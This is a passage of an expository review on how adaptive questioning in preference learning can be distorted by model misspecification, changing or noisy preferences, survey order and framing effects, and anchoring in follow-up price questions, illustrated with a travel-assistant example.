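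Danaf and colleagues state that their result assumes stable preferences unless the model explicitly describes how preferences change, and that learning and fatigue can violate this assumption. They suggest letting the amount of noise vary with the number of questions already asked. This would help if respondents become more careless, but not if earlier questions push their answers in one direction.

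*Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) used a randomly ordered Facebook survey to estimate how much bias an adaptive questionnaire could introduce. Moving a question from the beginning to the end changed the answers by about 0.3 standard deviations at worst, and the effect of the preceding question was usually below 0.2. These effects are small, but they wouldn't necessarily average out, because an adaptive learner may repeat the same few sequences. Near-ties would also magnify them.

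### Other ways for the model to be wrong

The choice of questions also matters when the response model is wrong about something other than history. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations of people choosing between a gamble and no change in their money. The learner assumed they followed expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When this was true, choosing questions by information gain led to the same predictions as random questions, but sooner. When the simulated people instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, the learner that chose its questions made systematically worse predictions than the one that asked random questions. Both learners updated by Bayes' rule on all their data,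 but this did not prevent the adaptive learner's errors.

The reason is that the best fit of a wrong model depends on which questions the learner asks. Suppose the traveller would pay $25 for each of the first ten hours saved, but only $10 for each hour after that. The assistant's model assumes that every hour is worth the same to her. If the assistant draws questions at random from the timetable, few of them will involve saving more than ten hours, and it will estimate about $25 an hour, which is right for nearly every flight she will take. But if it prefers questions about saving 60 hours, because they look more informative, it will find that she would pay $750, or $12.50 an hour. It will then recommend slow flights when she would rather pay for faster ones.

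Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, note that an active learner uses its model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. They prove an upper bound on its prediction error that grows with the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in deployment and how often the learner asks about it. If one kind of trip makes up 10% of bookings but only 1% of the questions, the largest ratio is at least 10. Expected information gain doesn't include this ratio. Adaptive questions don't always do worse when the model is wrong, though, because the errors they introduce sometimes offset the model's errors.

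A common remedy for unrepresentative questions is to give more weight to answers about situations that the learner asked about too rarely. This assumes that people would answer a given question the same way in the interview as in deployment. But the traveller accepts a $100 fare 38% of the time when the assistant works upwards from lower fares and 50% of the time when she books, so reweighting her answers wouldn't correct the estimate.

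Sloman and colleagues found that adaptive questioning did less harm when the learner assumed that choices were noisier than they really were, but this assumption also makes the learner draw weaker conclusions from each answer.

### Simulations of moral preferences

Keswani and colleagues simulated what happens when moral preferences violate the assumptions of active learning. In each setting, 50 artificial respondents compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each case had between 3 and 15 features, scored from 1 to 10, and a respondent usually judged it by a weighted sum of these scores. After 5 to 50 comparisons, the learner predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 new ones.

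The learner chose its comparisons in one of three ways: at random, by picking the pair it predicted to be closest to a tie, or by maximising information gain. When respondents were consistent and used a weighted sum, both active methods beat random selection in every case. Keswani and colleagues then changed one condition at a time.

| What changed | Where active selection still won | Where it did no better, or worse |
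|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons | Information gain, with five features, especially after an early change | Both methods, with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons |
| Respondents used if-then rules | Information gain, slightly, with many features | Both methods, with few features |
| Features interacted, or the learner couldn't see some of them | Both methods, when there were few interactions | Little or no advantage when many features were missing |
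| Noise in the answer | Information gain, even with heavy noise | The closest-tie method, with heavy noise |
| Noise in the preference | Only with very little noise | Both methods, at almost every other level |

Some respondents changed their preferences by dropping all but one feature, as people might do to save effort, while others began with one feature and later used them all. A third group switched to completely unrelated weights, which was the hardest change to follow. With ten features and a late change of any of these kinds, active selection was no more accurate than random selection for the rest of the 50 comparisons, and sometimes less. It had used its early questions on trade-offs that were close under the old preferences, and it kept choosing new questions partly based on those answers. After milder changes, such as dropping to the four most important features, active selection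 still had an advantage.

The number of features can matter even when the respondent's mind doesn't change. In the robotics simulation in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, choosing questions by information gain took 563 comparisons to reduce the error to 10%, while choosing them at random took 958. But with the largest number of features tested, information gain took more comparisons than random selection.

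Two features of Keswani and colleagues' design limit what we can conclude from their results on changing preferences. The learner gave old and new answers equal weight, and they acknowledge that discounting the early ones could help if you know beforehand that people's preferences take time to settle. More importantly, each change came after a fixed number of comparisons, no matter what the learner had asked, so the simulation doesn't cover people whose preferences change because of the questions. If some questions influence people more than others, adaptive and random questioning could leave the same person with different preferences. A learner could then predict her later answers well without having recovered what she wanted at the start.

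### Noise in the answer and noise in the preference

Answers can be inconsistent because the person slips when she reports a preference, or because the preference itself varies. Keswani and colleagues modelled the two cases as follows, where w is the list of a respondent's weights, Δ is the list of differences between the two options, and d is the number of features:

- Noise in the answer: she chooses A if w · Δ + ε > 0, where ε is a random error with standard deviation σ.
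- Noise in the preference: she chooses A if (w + η) · Δ > 0, where η adds a new random error to every weight each time, with standard deviation σ/√d.

When the noise is in the answer, the error is equally large for every question, so a learner can overcome it by asking about bigger trade-offs, such as saving 60 hours instead of four.

When the noise is in the preference, the error is η · Δ. Its standard deviation is σ|Δ|/√d, so it grows in proportion to the size of the trade-off. Suppose the traveller's value of time averages $25 an hour but varies from day to day. If the assistant offers to save her time at $24 an hour, she will accept on any day when her value is above $24, whether the offer is for four hours or 60. A larger trade-off therefore doesn't make her answer more reliable, and active selection loses one of its main advantages over random questions. This probably explains much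 of the difference in the results.

Part of the difference may just reflect scale, though. If the features are spread evenly from 1 to 10, |Δ|/√d is about 4 for a typical random pair, so a given σ produces about four times as much noise when applied to the preference as when applied to the answer. A fairer comparison would set the two noise levels so that respondents contradict themselves equally often.

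Real people presumably have both kinds of noise. In the kidney-allocation study that prompted these simulations, many participants' estimated weights varied considerably between daily sessions. That looks more like noise in the preference, or a real change of mind, than like slips in answering, although weights estimated from 60 answers a day would vary somewhat anyway.

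## Survey experiments on wording, order and framing

The simulations had to assume how much an earlier question changes a later answer. Survey researchers have measured this effect since the 1940s. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send news home. The share was 73% when interviewers first asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) recount this result in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* and repeat two similar experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries.

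### The split-sample design

These experiments use a split-sample design. Researchers divide the respondents at random and give each half a different version of the questionnaire. Because only chance decides who gets which version, the two halves hold the same opinions on average. If a share T of people really favour admitting the reporters, and the two versions raise the share who say so by b₁ and b₂, then

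difference between the halves = (T + b₁) − (T + b₂) = b₁ − b₂

The true opinion, T, drops out, so researchers can detect a distortion without knowing it. This is very useful because there is no record to check opinions against. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that a factual question at least has a true answer for each person.

The design measures only the gap between two versions, so it can't show whether 37% or 73% is closer to what Americans thought in 1948. Because it compares averages, it also misses any distortion that pushes some people up and as many others down. And it needs many respondents. With 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, chance often produces a gap of three points, and a gap has to exceed about six to be statistically significant.

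In the reporter experiment, the higher figure may even better reflect what people think. The usual explanation is that the question about American reporters reminds people of fairness, so they grant the other side's reporters the same right. If they would endorse that reasoning after thinking it over, the answers they gave when the communist question came first were less considered.

### Four stages of answering

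Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski (2000), in *The psychology of survey response*, divide answering a question into comprehension, retrieval, judgment and reporting. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) had already explained, in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, how earlier questions can interfere at each stage.

At the comprehension stage, the respondent works out what the question is about. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, a real but obscure bill before Congress. After neutral questions, 37.5% gave an opinion, a third of them in favour. After a block of questions on inflation, 45% gave an opinion, about three-fifths of them in favour, presumably because they took the bill for an anti-inflation measure. The effect disappeared when the researchers scattered the inflation questions through the questionnaire. In a replication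 with another unfamiliar issue, it also disappeared when the wording made the issue clear.

Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious Public Affairs Act, and about a third took a side. Far fewer did so if the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise note that answers shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know", a reply that the logistic formula doesn't include.

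Answers about the Monetary Control Bill suggest that non-attitudes like these are not random and so do not cancel out. People who had little idea what the bill was leaned in the direction the previous questions suggested. A learner that invents an unfamiliar situation and describes it after several questions about cost may get an answer based on cost.

*Belief accessibility and context effects in attitude measurement* describes retrieval as a kind of sampling, in which many respondents recall only some of their beliefs about an issue, mostly those that come to mind easily, and earlier questions affect which ones do. Tourangeau and Rasinski found more support for legal abortion after four questions on women's rights than after four on traditional values, with support after neutral questions in between. They expect this effect only among people with mixed views, because a firm opponent of abortion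 has no favourable beliefs to recall.

In the judgment stage, the respondent weighs what she has recalled, often against some standard. The fairness norm in the reporter experiment affects this stage, and answer options can too. In a 1985 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group chose from a scale whose highest option was "more than two and a half hours", and 16.2% picked it. The other group's scale had "up to two and a half hours" as its lowest option, and 37.5% reported watching more than that. The true share can't match both figures, so at least one scale distorted the answers. Respondents apparently assumed that the middle of the scale represented the average viewer and placed themselves in relation to it.

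Finally, the respondent reports her judgment, which she has to fit to the options offered and may edit to look consistent or reasonable. Tourangeau and Rasinski describe a moderate supporter of abortion rights who, after several pro-choice answers in a row, gives a pro-life one so that the interviewer won't take her for an extremist.

The stages are easier to separate in theory than in data. For example, people who have watched a lot of news about energy judge the president more by his energy policy. This could be because they recall the policy more readily or because they give it more weight.

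### Assimilation and contrast

An earlier question can shift a later answer towards it, which psychologists call assimilation, or away from it, which they call contrast. Tourangeau and Rasinski call these effects carryover and backfire, and expect them under different conditions.

| Stage | Assimilation is likely when | Contrast is likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The issue is unfamiliar and related questions come just before it | A general question follows a specific one, and people think they have already covered that part |
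| Retrieval | Earlier questions bring beliefs to mind without people noticing | People notice the influence and discount it |
| Judgment | Earlier questions suggest a norm, or a typical case to compare with | The earlier case is extreme |
| Reporting | People care about the issue and see that the answers should agree | People care less and want to seem moderate |

The first experiment that Stark and colleagues repeated showed assimilation. In 1947, 14% of Americans would let businesses spend money on election campaigns when that question came first, and 23% would let unions do so when theirs did. When each question came second, support was 24% for businesses and 16% for unions, as if people felt they had to treat the two alike. If fairness is the reason, the effect should appear only where people already favour one group over the other. It appeared in six of the seven new samples with such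 a preference and in none of the four without one. In the United States, the effect was smaller than in 1947, at 5 to 6 points.

The second experiment is a case of contrast. In 1979, 61% of Americans would allow an abortion for a married woman who wants no more children, but only 48% would when first asked about a serious defect in the baby. One explanation is that wanting no more children seems a weak reason beside a birth defect, much as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Another is that people take the second question to exclude birth defects, which they have just answered about. Both explanations require people to regard the birth defect as the stronger reason. The effect replicates well, appearing in 10 of the 11 new samples where people did regard it that way and reaching about 21 points in Germany. But it also appeared in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where support for abortion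 was about the same for either reason, so neither explanation accounts for all of it.

Researchers often can't predict even the direction in which an earlier question will shift later answers. In one survey, fewer people called themselves very happy overall when they had just answered a question about their marriage, perhaps because they understood the second question as "aside from your marriage". Smith's *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects* reports the opposite from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Of the people with very happy marriages, 56% said they were very happy overall when the marriage question came first, and 48% when it came second. In another experiment, people who briefly recalled good events from their past rated their present lives lower than people who recalled bad ones, but the pattern reversed when people recalled the events vividly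 and in detail.

This is awkward for a learner, because correcting for a context effect requires at least knowing its sign.

### The same facts in different words

Order effects occur when what comes before a question changes the answer. Framing effects come from describing the same facts differently, so they directly test whether an answer is faithful.

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the first programme. Other students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first.

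Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, in the Many Labs project, with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people. They found a clear effect in the same direction, about half the size of the original. Its interpretation is less settled. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two descriptions state different facts and it is reasonable to answer them differently. A learner that rewords its queries to test for framing effects must likewise determine which wordings people regard as equivalent.

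Questions worded with apparent opposites can also get inconsistent answers. In an example from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people's answers depend on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. A wording effect found in one country may not appear in another. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) attribute the uneven results of one wording experiment across countries to differences in cultural values.

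### Moral dilemmas

In the trolley problem, most people find it more acceptable to divert the train than to push a man in front of it when that is the only way to stop it. People who have just judged the push tend to judge the diversion more harshly, but judging the diversion first has much less effect on their view of the push.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training protects people from order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave pairs of dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. All three groups showed effects of similar size. The order of the dilemmas also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

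In a second study (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a version of the disease problem and asked some participants to pause and think about other ways of describing the case. The pause didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or already had a stable opinion on them, were as susceptible as the rest.

A learner might use the trolley problem to tell consequentialists from deontologists. If it asks about pushing someone in front of the trolley before it asks about diverting the trolley, more people will look like deontologists on the second question. The learner might then check its conclusion by asking whether the person accepts the principle behind her answers. That check isn't independent, at least for philosophers, because the order of the cases can affect whether they accept the principle as well as how they judge the cases.

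### People who label data

Order effects occur when people rate text for a machine, as well as in opinion polls. *Annotation Sensitivity* summarises a 2022 experiment in which Jacob Beck and colleagues had people label tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the screen about hate speech came first, and 39.3% when it came second. The share they labelled offensive hardly changed, at 35.4% and 33.8%. In 2024, Beck and colleagues found that the order of the tweets themselves also changed people's judgments.

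A recent experiment comes closer to the pairwise queries that preference learners use. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot replies, one reply after the other, on a scale from 1 to 100. The replies were presented as either text or speech. People rated whichever reply came second a few points higher. Other researchers have reported a bias towards the first reply, so designers of preference learners can't assume that the bias always goes one way.

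An order effect of a few points would rarely matter in a clear case. When people declared a winner, their ratings of the two replies differed by 42 points on average for text and 28 for speech. But when they called a pair a tie, the ratings differed by only three or four points, about the size of the order effect. This fits the logistic formula, in which irrelevant influences matter most for close calls, although the researchers did not set out to test it.

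Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in the ratings over 20 pairs, even though people worked faster as they went on. However, their pairs came in random order, while a learner that has narrowed its search to one trade-off will present many queries about it in succession. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, report that after several subjective texts in a row, one annotator felt she had begun to look for signs of objectivity and had rated the next texts as more objective than she otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, but near-identical queries might produce a similar contrast effect.

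### How common the effects are, and who is susceptible

The best-known experiments are famous partly because their effects are large. *Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (Smith, 1988) examined how common order effects are by comparing versions of the survey that, for practical reasons, asked questions in different orders. Smith judged that 11 or 12 of more than 500 items showed real order effects. These averaged 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, on whether most people can be trusted, was 11 points. An earlier search through 113 questions in a Detroit survey found eight significant differences, when chance alone would produce about six.

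Combining the two, Smith estimates that an unplanned order effect occurs once in every 40 to 60 questions. He thinks this is too low, because both surveys kept closely related questions together in a fixed order, and those are the ones most likely to affect each other. When researchers deliberately vary the order of related questions, they find effects more often. Tourangeau, Singer and Presser (2003), in *Context Effects in Attitude Surveys*, ran five such experiments in each of two surveys on privacy, and four of the five produced significant effects both times. But the order of those questions didn't change the answers to attitude questions later in the questionnaire.

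A learner's queries are usually variations on a single trade-off, so they resemble the privacy questions more than a general survey. The rate of one in 40 to 60 is therefore probably too optimistic for them. Smith's list of susceptible questions includes those with ambiguous terms and very broad ones, such as whether people are generally helpful, while questions about simple facts about the respondent were almost immune. This is somewhat encouraging for a choice between two flights with stated prices and times, which is narrower and clearer than most of the susceptible questions, but not for a choice between two moral principles.

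Survey researchers have long suspected that people with weak opinions are the most easily swayed, but the evidence is mixed. Stark and colleagues tested in each sample whether education, a common stand-in for how firmly people have formed their views, changed the size of the order effects. Two of 44 tests in the campaign-money experiment and three of 56 in the abortion experiment were significant, about what chance would produce. When they pooled all the samples, more educated people showed a slightly smaller effect on the abortion question. Jon Krosnick and Howard Schuman asked people directly in 1988 how important and certain their attitudes were, and found little sign that weaker attitudes were more susceptible to changes in a question. The order effects among philosophers judging trolley problems are also evidence against the idea, since few people have thought harder about those problems.

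There is better support for the related idea that people with mixed views are susceptible. Tourangeau and Rasinski found them the most sensitive to changes in wording, and cite a review that reached a similar conclusion about context. Mixed views needn't be weak, since someone can care deeply about both liberty and safety and still be torn between them. Someone who has never thought about an issue, on the other hand, may not have mixed views about it. A person's answer can therefore be susceptible even when she is known to care about the subject. This makes close calls the greater worry with a learner, because it selects trade-offs on which a person's considerations conflict.

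### When each person gets a different sequence

A fixed questionnaire gives everyone the same wording and question order, which helps protect comparisons between groups even when the percentages themselves are wrong. Stark and colleagues correlated countries' support for a proposal when the question came first with their support when it came second. The correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, so either order would have ranked the countries by support in nearly the same way. However, *Measurement*, a chapter on ageing and self-reports, warns that some context effects vary with age, so old and young people can appear to disagree when they are only responding differently to the questionnaire.

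An adaptive learner loses much of this protection. Take two travellers who both value an hour at $25 and whose answers shift with the previous price, as in the earlier example. Because of a slip in an early answer, one sees the $100 question after a lower price and accepts 38% of the time, while the other sees it after a higher price and accepts 62% of the time. The assistant then wrongly infers that their preferences differ. With a fixed questionnaire, both would have reached $100 from the same side, and the assistant would have been wrong about both by the same amount.

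An order effect is a more serious problem if its size depends on how the person answered the earlier question. Smith found this dependence in 8 of the 10 order effects he examined. For instance, asking people whether they agreed with gloomy statements about society, such as that the rich get richer and the poor get poorer, lowered their confidence in major companies. Among those who agreed with that statement, 23% had a great deal of confidence when the question about companies came first and 12% when it came second. Among those who disagreed, 39% did in either order.

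Confidence in companies dropped most among people who agreed with exactly three of the six statements. Of these, 33% had a great deal of confidence when the confidence question came first, but only 10% did when it came after the statements. Among people who rejected all six, the share seemed to rise from 40% to 51.5%, though there were only 108 of them and the rise could be chance. Smith suggests that the group that agreed with three included many people without fixed opinions, but he found only slight evidence of this.

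With a fixed questionnaire, researchers can estimate such an effect by comparing people who gave the same earlier answer but saw the questions in a different order. A purely adaptive learner rules out that comparison because it uses earlier answers to choose the next question. People who answer differently see different questions, while everyone who gives the same answers sees the same next question. Like the assistant that only ever raises its prices, the learner can't separate the preference from the effect of earlier questions.

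Order effects may be weaker when the questions are further apart. The privacy experiments suggest that effects fade quickly, and Smith found that the gloomy statements lowered confidence only in the first of 13 institutions. Putting unrelated questions in between generally weakens order effects, though some well-known ones survive a long run of them. A learner that asks only about its most informative trade-off puts no unrelated questions in between, so each answer comes straight after the query most likely to affect it.

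## Experiments on follow-up questions set by earlier answers

The survey experiments described so far gave everyone in a group the same questions in the same order. Economists have also run experiments in which later questions depend on a person's earlier answers. The format is simple enough that they can vary the first question at random and see how it affects the later answers.

### Unfolding brackets

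Many people don't know how much money they have, or won't tell an interviewer. *Anchoring Effects in the HRS* (Hurd, 1997) reports that in one survey of older Americans, only 54% of those who owned stocks put a value on them. Interviewers often follow up with unfolding brackets. They ask whether the amount is more than some figure, then name a higher figure after a yes or a lower one after a no, until the answers place the amount within a range. A travel assistant might use the same method to find the most that someone would pay to save four hours.

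*Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly* (Hurd, McFadden and colleagues, 1998) reports a 1995 experiment with 4,855 people, most of them over 70. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of seven sets of questions, which started at different figures. For household spending in the past month, the first figure was $500, $1,000, $2,000 or $5,000. The final ranges were the same for everyone, so the starting figure should have made no difference.

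| First figure | Median monthly spending |
|---|---|
| $500 | $886 |
| $1,000 | $1,090 |
| $2,000 | $1,326 |
| $5,000 | $1,455 |

The median answer was 64% higher with the highest starting point than with the lowest. This is anchoring, the pull of an answer towards a value mentioned in the question. The pattern for savings was less regular. Among people with savings accounts, the median balance was $11,750 when the questions started at $1,000 and $24,670 when they started at $50,000, but only $19,490 when they started at $200,000. In a comment published with the chapter, the economist James Smith suggests that people may not take such a high figure seriously, since few have that much in a savings account. He also thinks these two questions are probably among the worst cases. The first asked people to add up their household's spending for a month, and the second used the term "savings account",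 which he considered so dated that he wouldn't have known what the interviewer meant.

The lowest estimate of spending was not the most accurate. In a separate survey that recorded spending by category, households of the same age had a median of $1,224 a month, between the results for the $1,000 and $2,000 starting points. People given no starting point had a median of $1,000. They seem to have underestimated their spending, and a high starting point partly offset this error among other respondents.

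To explain the effect, Hurd and colleagues assume that people compare their spending with a blurred version of each figure. Someone who spends q says yes to a figure b if

q > b + η

where η is a random error that averages zero and changes with each question. The errors were largest at the first question, and an error there is hard to undo, because someone who wrongly says yes to $5,000 never hears a lower figure. Since few people spend that much, many more can wrongly say yes than can wrongly say no. The counts in van Soest and Hurd (2004), in *A Test for Anchoring and Yea-Saying in Experimental Consumption Data*, fit this account. Of the people who went straight to the brackets, 5.9% said they spent at least $5,000 when the questions started there, but only 1.1% ended up in that range when the questions started at $500.

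### Whether the first answer is already distorted

Van Soest and Hurd used the same spending data to test whether anchoring affected only the follow-up questions, in which case a learner could at least trust the first answer. One random group was asked an open question first, and only those who couldn't answer it went on to the brackets. The other group went straight to the brackets. Both groups came from the same population, so if the open answers and the first bracket answers were all correct, equal shares of each group should have reported spending less than a given amount.

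The shares were nearly equal for $500, at 18% of the first group and 17% of the second. But they were 49% and 42% for $1,000, and 79% and 70% for $2,000. Anchoring at the first question should push people towards yes when the figure is high and towards no when it is low. Here the answers leaned towards yes, and more so at higher figures.

Yea-saying, the habit of answering yes whatever the figure, explains this pattern more simply. If about 17% of people do this, their answers are wrong only when they spend less than the figure they are asked about. Few people spend less than $500 a month, so yea-saying causes few errors at that figure, but most spend less than $2,000, and there it would make about 15% of all answers wrong. Once van Soest and Hurd allowed for yea-saying, they found no detectable anchoring in the first answer. However, their test assumes that the open answers were correct.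 If people underestimated their spending when they named their own figure, that could explain some of the gap.

Asking people to choose between two options, as preference learners usually do, easily avoids yea-saying, although people may then lean towards whichever option comes first. The follow-up answers, which van Soest and Hurd left out of their test, are a more serious problem for an adaptive learner.

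People seem to be more susceptible to anchoring when they are unsure of the answer. In 1996, researchers asked 7,387 people in their fifties and sixties about the value of their homes, starting at $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. Hurd found no consistent effect among people who had already stated the value earlier in the interview. Among their spouses, who had not, the median estimate rose from about $92,000 to $100,000 when the starting figure rose from $100,000 to $150,000, but raising it from $50,000 to $100,000 made little difference. The people who had already stated a value also knew the most about the household's finances, so we can't tell whether knowledge protected them or they just remembered their earlier answer. When a learner invents unfamiliar situations, people have neither knowledge nor an earlier answer to rely on.

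### Two questions about one price

Questions about spending and house values have correct answers, but economists use similar questions to measure preferences. To find out how much people value cleaner rivers, for example, they ask whether a household would pay £100 a year for them. The answer shows only whether the household values them at more or less than £100 a year. In 1991, Michael Hanemann, John Loomis and Barbara Kanninen proposed the double-bounded format, which adds a second question with a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no.

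The second question makes the survey much more statistically efficient. Suppose a household's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £200. Asking about £100 narrows it to a range £100 wide, and following up with £150 or £50 narrows that range to £50. Each answer provides 1 bit of information. A survey can therefore reach a given precision with fewer households, but only if people answer both questions from the same valuation, and several teams in the 1990s found that they often didn't.

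A common model of the mismatch, which Joseph Herriges and Jason Shogren applied in 1996, is a weighted average:

value after the first question = (1 − γ) × prior value + γ × first bid

The first bid is the first price a person hears, and γ measures how strongly it shifts their valuation, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete adoption of the bid. This shift doesn't change the first answer, because the weighted average of the bid and the person's prior value always lies on the same side of the bid as the prior value.

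Suppose that saving four hours is worth $100 to the traveller, that γ is 0.3, and that she makes no random errors. If the travel assistant first asks whether she would pay $60, she says yes, and her value becomes 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $60 = $88. If it first asks about $140, she says no, and her value becomes 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $140 = $112.

| First price | Answer | Value afterwards | Second price | Answer | Range the assistant infers |
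|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Yes | $88 | $95 | No | $60 to $95 |
| $140 | No | $112 | $105 | Yes | $105 to $140 |

The two ranges don't overlap, and neither contains $100. After hearing $60, she would still have accepted $80, because she answers wrongly only for prices between $88 and $100. But a learner that keeps narrowing its search will end up asking about those prices. If only the first price influences her answers, further questions will increase the assistant's confidence that four hours are worth $88 to her, or $112 if it started high.

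An assistant that knew γ could work backwards:

prior value = (value after the first question − γ × first bid) / (1 − γ)

This gives ($88 − $18)/0.7 = $100. If the assistant wrongly assumed a γ of 0.5, it would get ($88 − $30)/0.5 = $116, which is further from the true $100 than the uncorrected $88. Economists can't estimate γ from one traveller's answers after a single starting price, which is one reason they randomise that price.

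### Other reasons to refuse the second price

The traveller might refuse $95 after accepting $60 even if her valuation hadn't changed. She may feel that she already has a deal at $60, so paying $95 looks like losing $35. J. R. DeShazo proposed this explanation in 2002 and found that it fitted double-bounded data better than anchoring did.

She may instead be bargaining. If the assistant has just mentioned $60, she may conclude that a ticket is available at that price and hold out for it. In surveys about public goods, people may take the first price as information about what the project will cost, and then refuse to pay more or see a lower second price as a bargain. Economic theory predicts that people will answer a single yes-or-no question about a price truthfully, but a second price gives them a reason to answer strategically. This is a problem for any learner whose questions visibly depend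 on earlier answers.

In 2002, Joseph Cooper, Hanemann and Giovanni Signorello tried to remove the surprise of the second price with the one-and-one-half-bound format. The interviewer says in advance that the cost will be between two amounts, then asks about one of them, chosen at random. The interviewer asks about the other amount only if the first answer doesn't settle it, that is, if the person accepts the lower amount or refuses the higher one.

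Bateman, Day and colleagues (2006), in *Incentive compatibility and procedural invariance testing*, tested this format with 1,254 households in and around Norwich. Phosphates from sewage pollute local rivers and lakes, and interviewers asked whether people would pay higher water bills to remove them. The researchers asked about the same price at different points in the sequence of questions, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of acceptance. The table shows the predictions for £100, with the results in the last row. Anyone who refused a lower price counts as refusing £100, and anyone who accepted a higher price counts as accepting £100, so each percentage covers the whole group.

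| Explanation | £100 second, after a higher price | £100 first, with a higher price to follow | £100 first, with a lower price to follow | £100 second, after a lower price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable values | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Loss framing, or holding out for the lower price | Same | Same | Same | Lower |
| Anchoring on the first price only | Higher | Same | Same | Lower |
| Equal pull from both announced prices | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
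| Pull from both prices, mostly from the first | Highest | Higher | Lower | Lowest |
| Acceptance in Norwich | 48–62% | 42–47% | 31–37% | 22–33% |

At the extremes, 61.5% accepted £100 when the first price was £200, and 22.1% did when it was £25. The experiment allowed 48 such comparisons across all the prices. The difference was in the direction expected if both prices, mainly the first, pulled valuations toward them in 44 of the 48, and it was statistically significant in 23 of the 48. The average value per household was £97 using only the first answers and £86 using only the second.

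The evidence is stronger for the second answers than for the first. In the raw percentages, people accepted £100 more often when a higher price was to follow than when a lower one was. But when Bateman and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for income and other characteristics, the first answers no longer differed between the two cases.

They interpret the overall pattern as strategic, with people treating the first price as the likelier cost of the project. That is plausible, but an unthinking pull towards both numbers, stronger for the first, would produce the same acceptance rates. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary what people believe about where the prices come from. Beliefs about cost can't explain every case of anchoring, since psychologists have found it even when people knew the number was random. But if the traveller does take the assistant's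 prices as information, refusing $95 may be sensible, even though it doesn't show what four hours are worth to her.

### Health and apartments

Most early estimates of γ came from environmental projects, which people rarely have to put a price on. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, asked instead about people's own health, which everyone cares about. In an online survey in Spain, people chose between their present life and a life in perfect health with less money to spend. In the first question, the cut in spending was 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random. In the second, the cut was larger if they had chosen perfect health and smaller if they hadn't. Finally, they stated the most they would give up. Removing careless responses left 1,184 people.

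Judging by their two choices, 46% of people would give up more than a quarter of their spending if the first cut was 12.5%, compared with 60% if it was 25% and 69% if it was 50%. The first cut also affected the amounts people stated themselves. Compared with a first cut of 25%, starting at 12.5% lowered the stated amount by about 7% of a person's spending, and starting at 50% raised it by about 10%. Almost a third of people initially stated an amount that contradicted their two choices.

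Using the weighted-average model, Burone and Leitner estimate γ at about 0.30, assuming that only the first bid matters. Earlier estimates for environmental goods ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, although Herriges and Shogren found no effect in one of their two groups. Burone and Leitner suggest that their estimate is lower because people have clearer preferences about their health, but the studies also used different models, so the comparison is loose. People with a university education, and those who said they could picture the imaginary life clearly, were less affected by the highest starting point.

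The effect of the second bid is harder to measure because that bid depends on the first answer. Someone who cares a lot about her health will accept the first cut, see a larger one, and then state a high figure, even if the second bid had no influence on her. A simple regression on these data attributes nearly all of the effect to the second bid and almost none to the first. Burone and Leitner corrected for this by using factors that affected which second bid people saw but probably not how much they valued health, such as whether they answered on a phone or a laptop. The estimates were then 0.42 for the first bid and 0.03 for the second, though the second is so uncertain that the true effect could be as large as 0.3. The same difficulty arises with any learner that adapts its questions to earlier answers.

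They also doubt that working backwards from a known γ recovers a person's true value. The questions themselves may change what she is willing to pay, and she may not have had a definite value beforehand.

Anchoring also affects questions that don't ask about willingness to pay. Decision analysts often draw a curve of how much a person values each level of something, such as rent. To find its midpoint, they look for the rent that splits the full reduction into two parts she values equally. The analyst usually suggests a figure and adjusts it in response to her answers. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) tested the effect of the suggestion on 320 people who imagined renting an apartment for between €700 and €1,500 a month. Some considered €860 and then €1,020, while others considered €1,340 and then €1,180.

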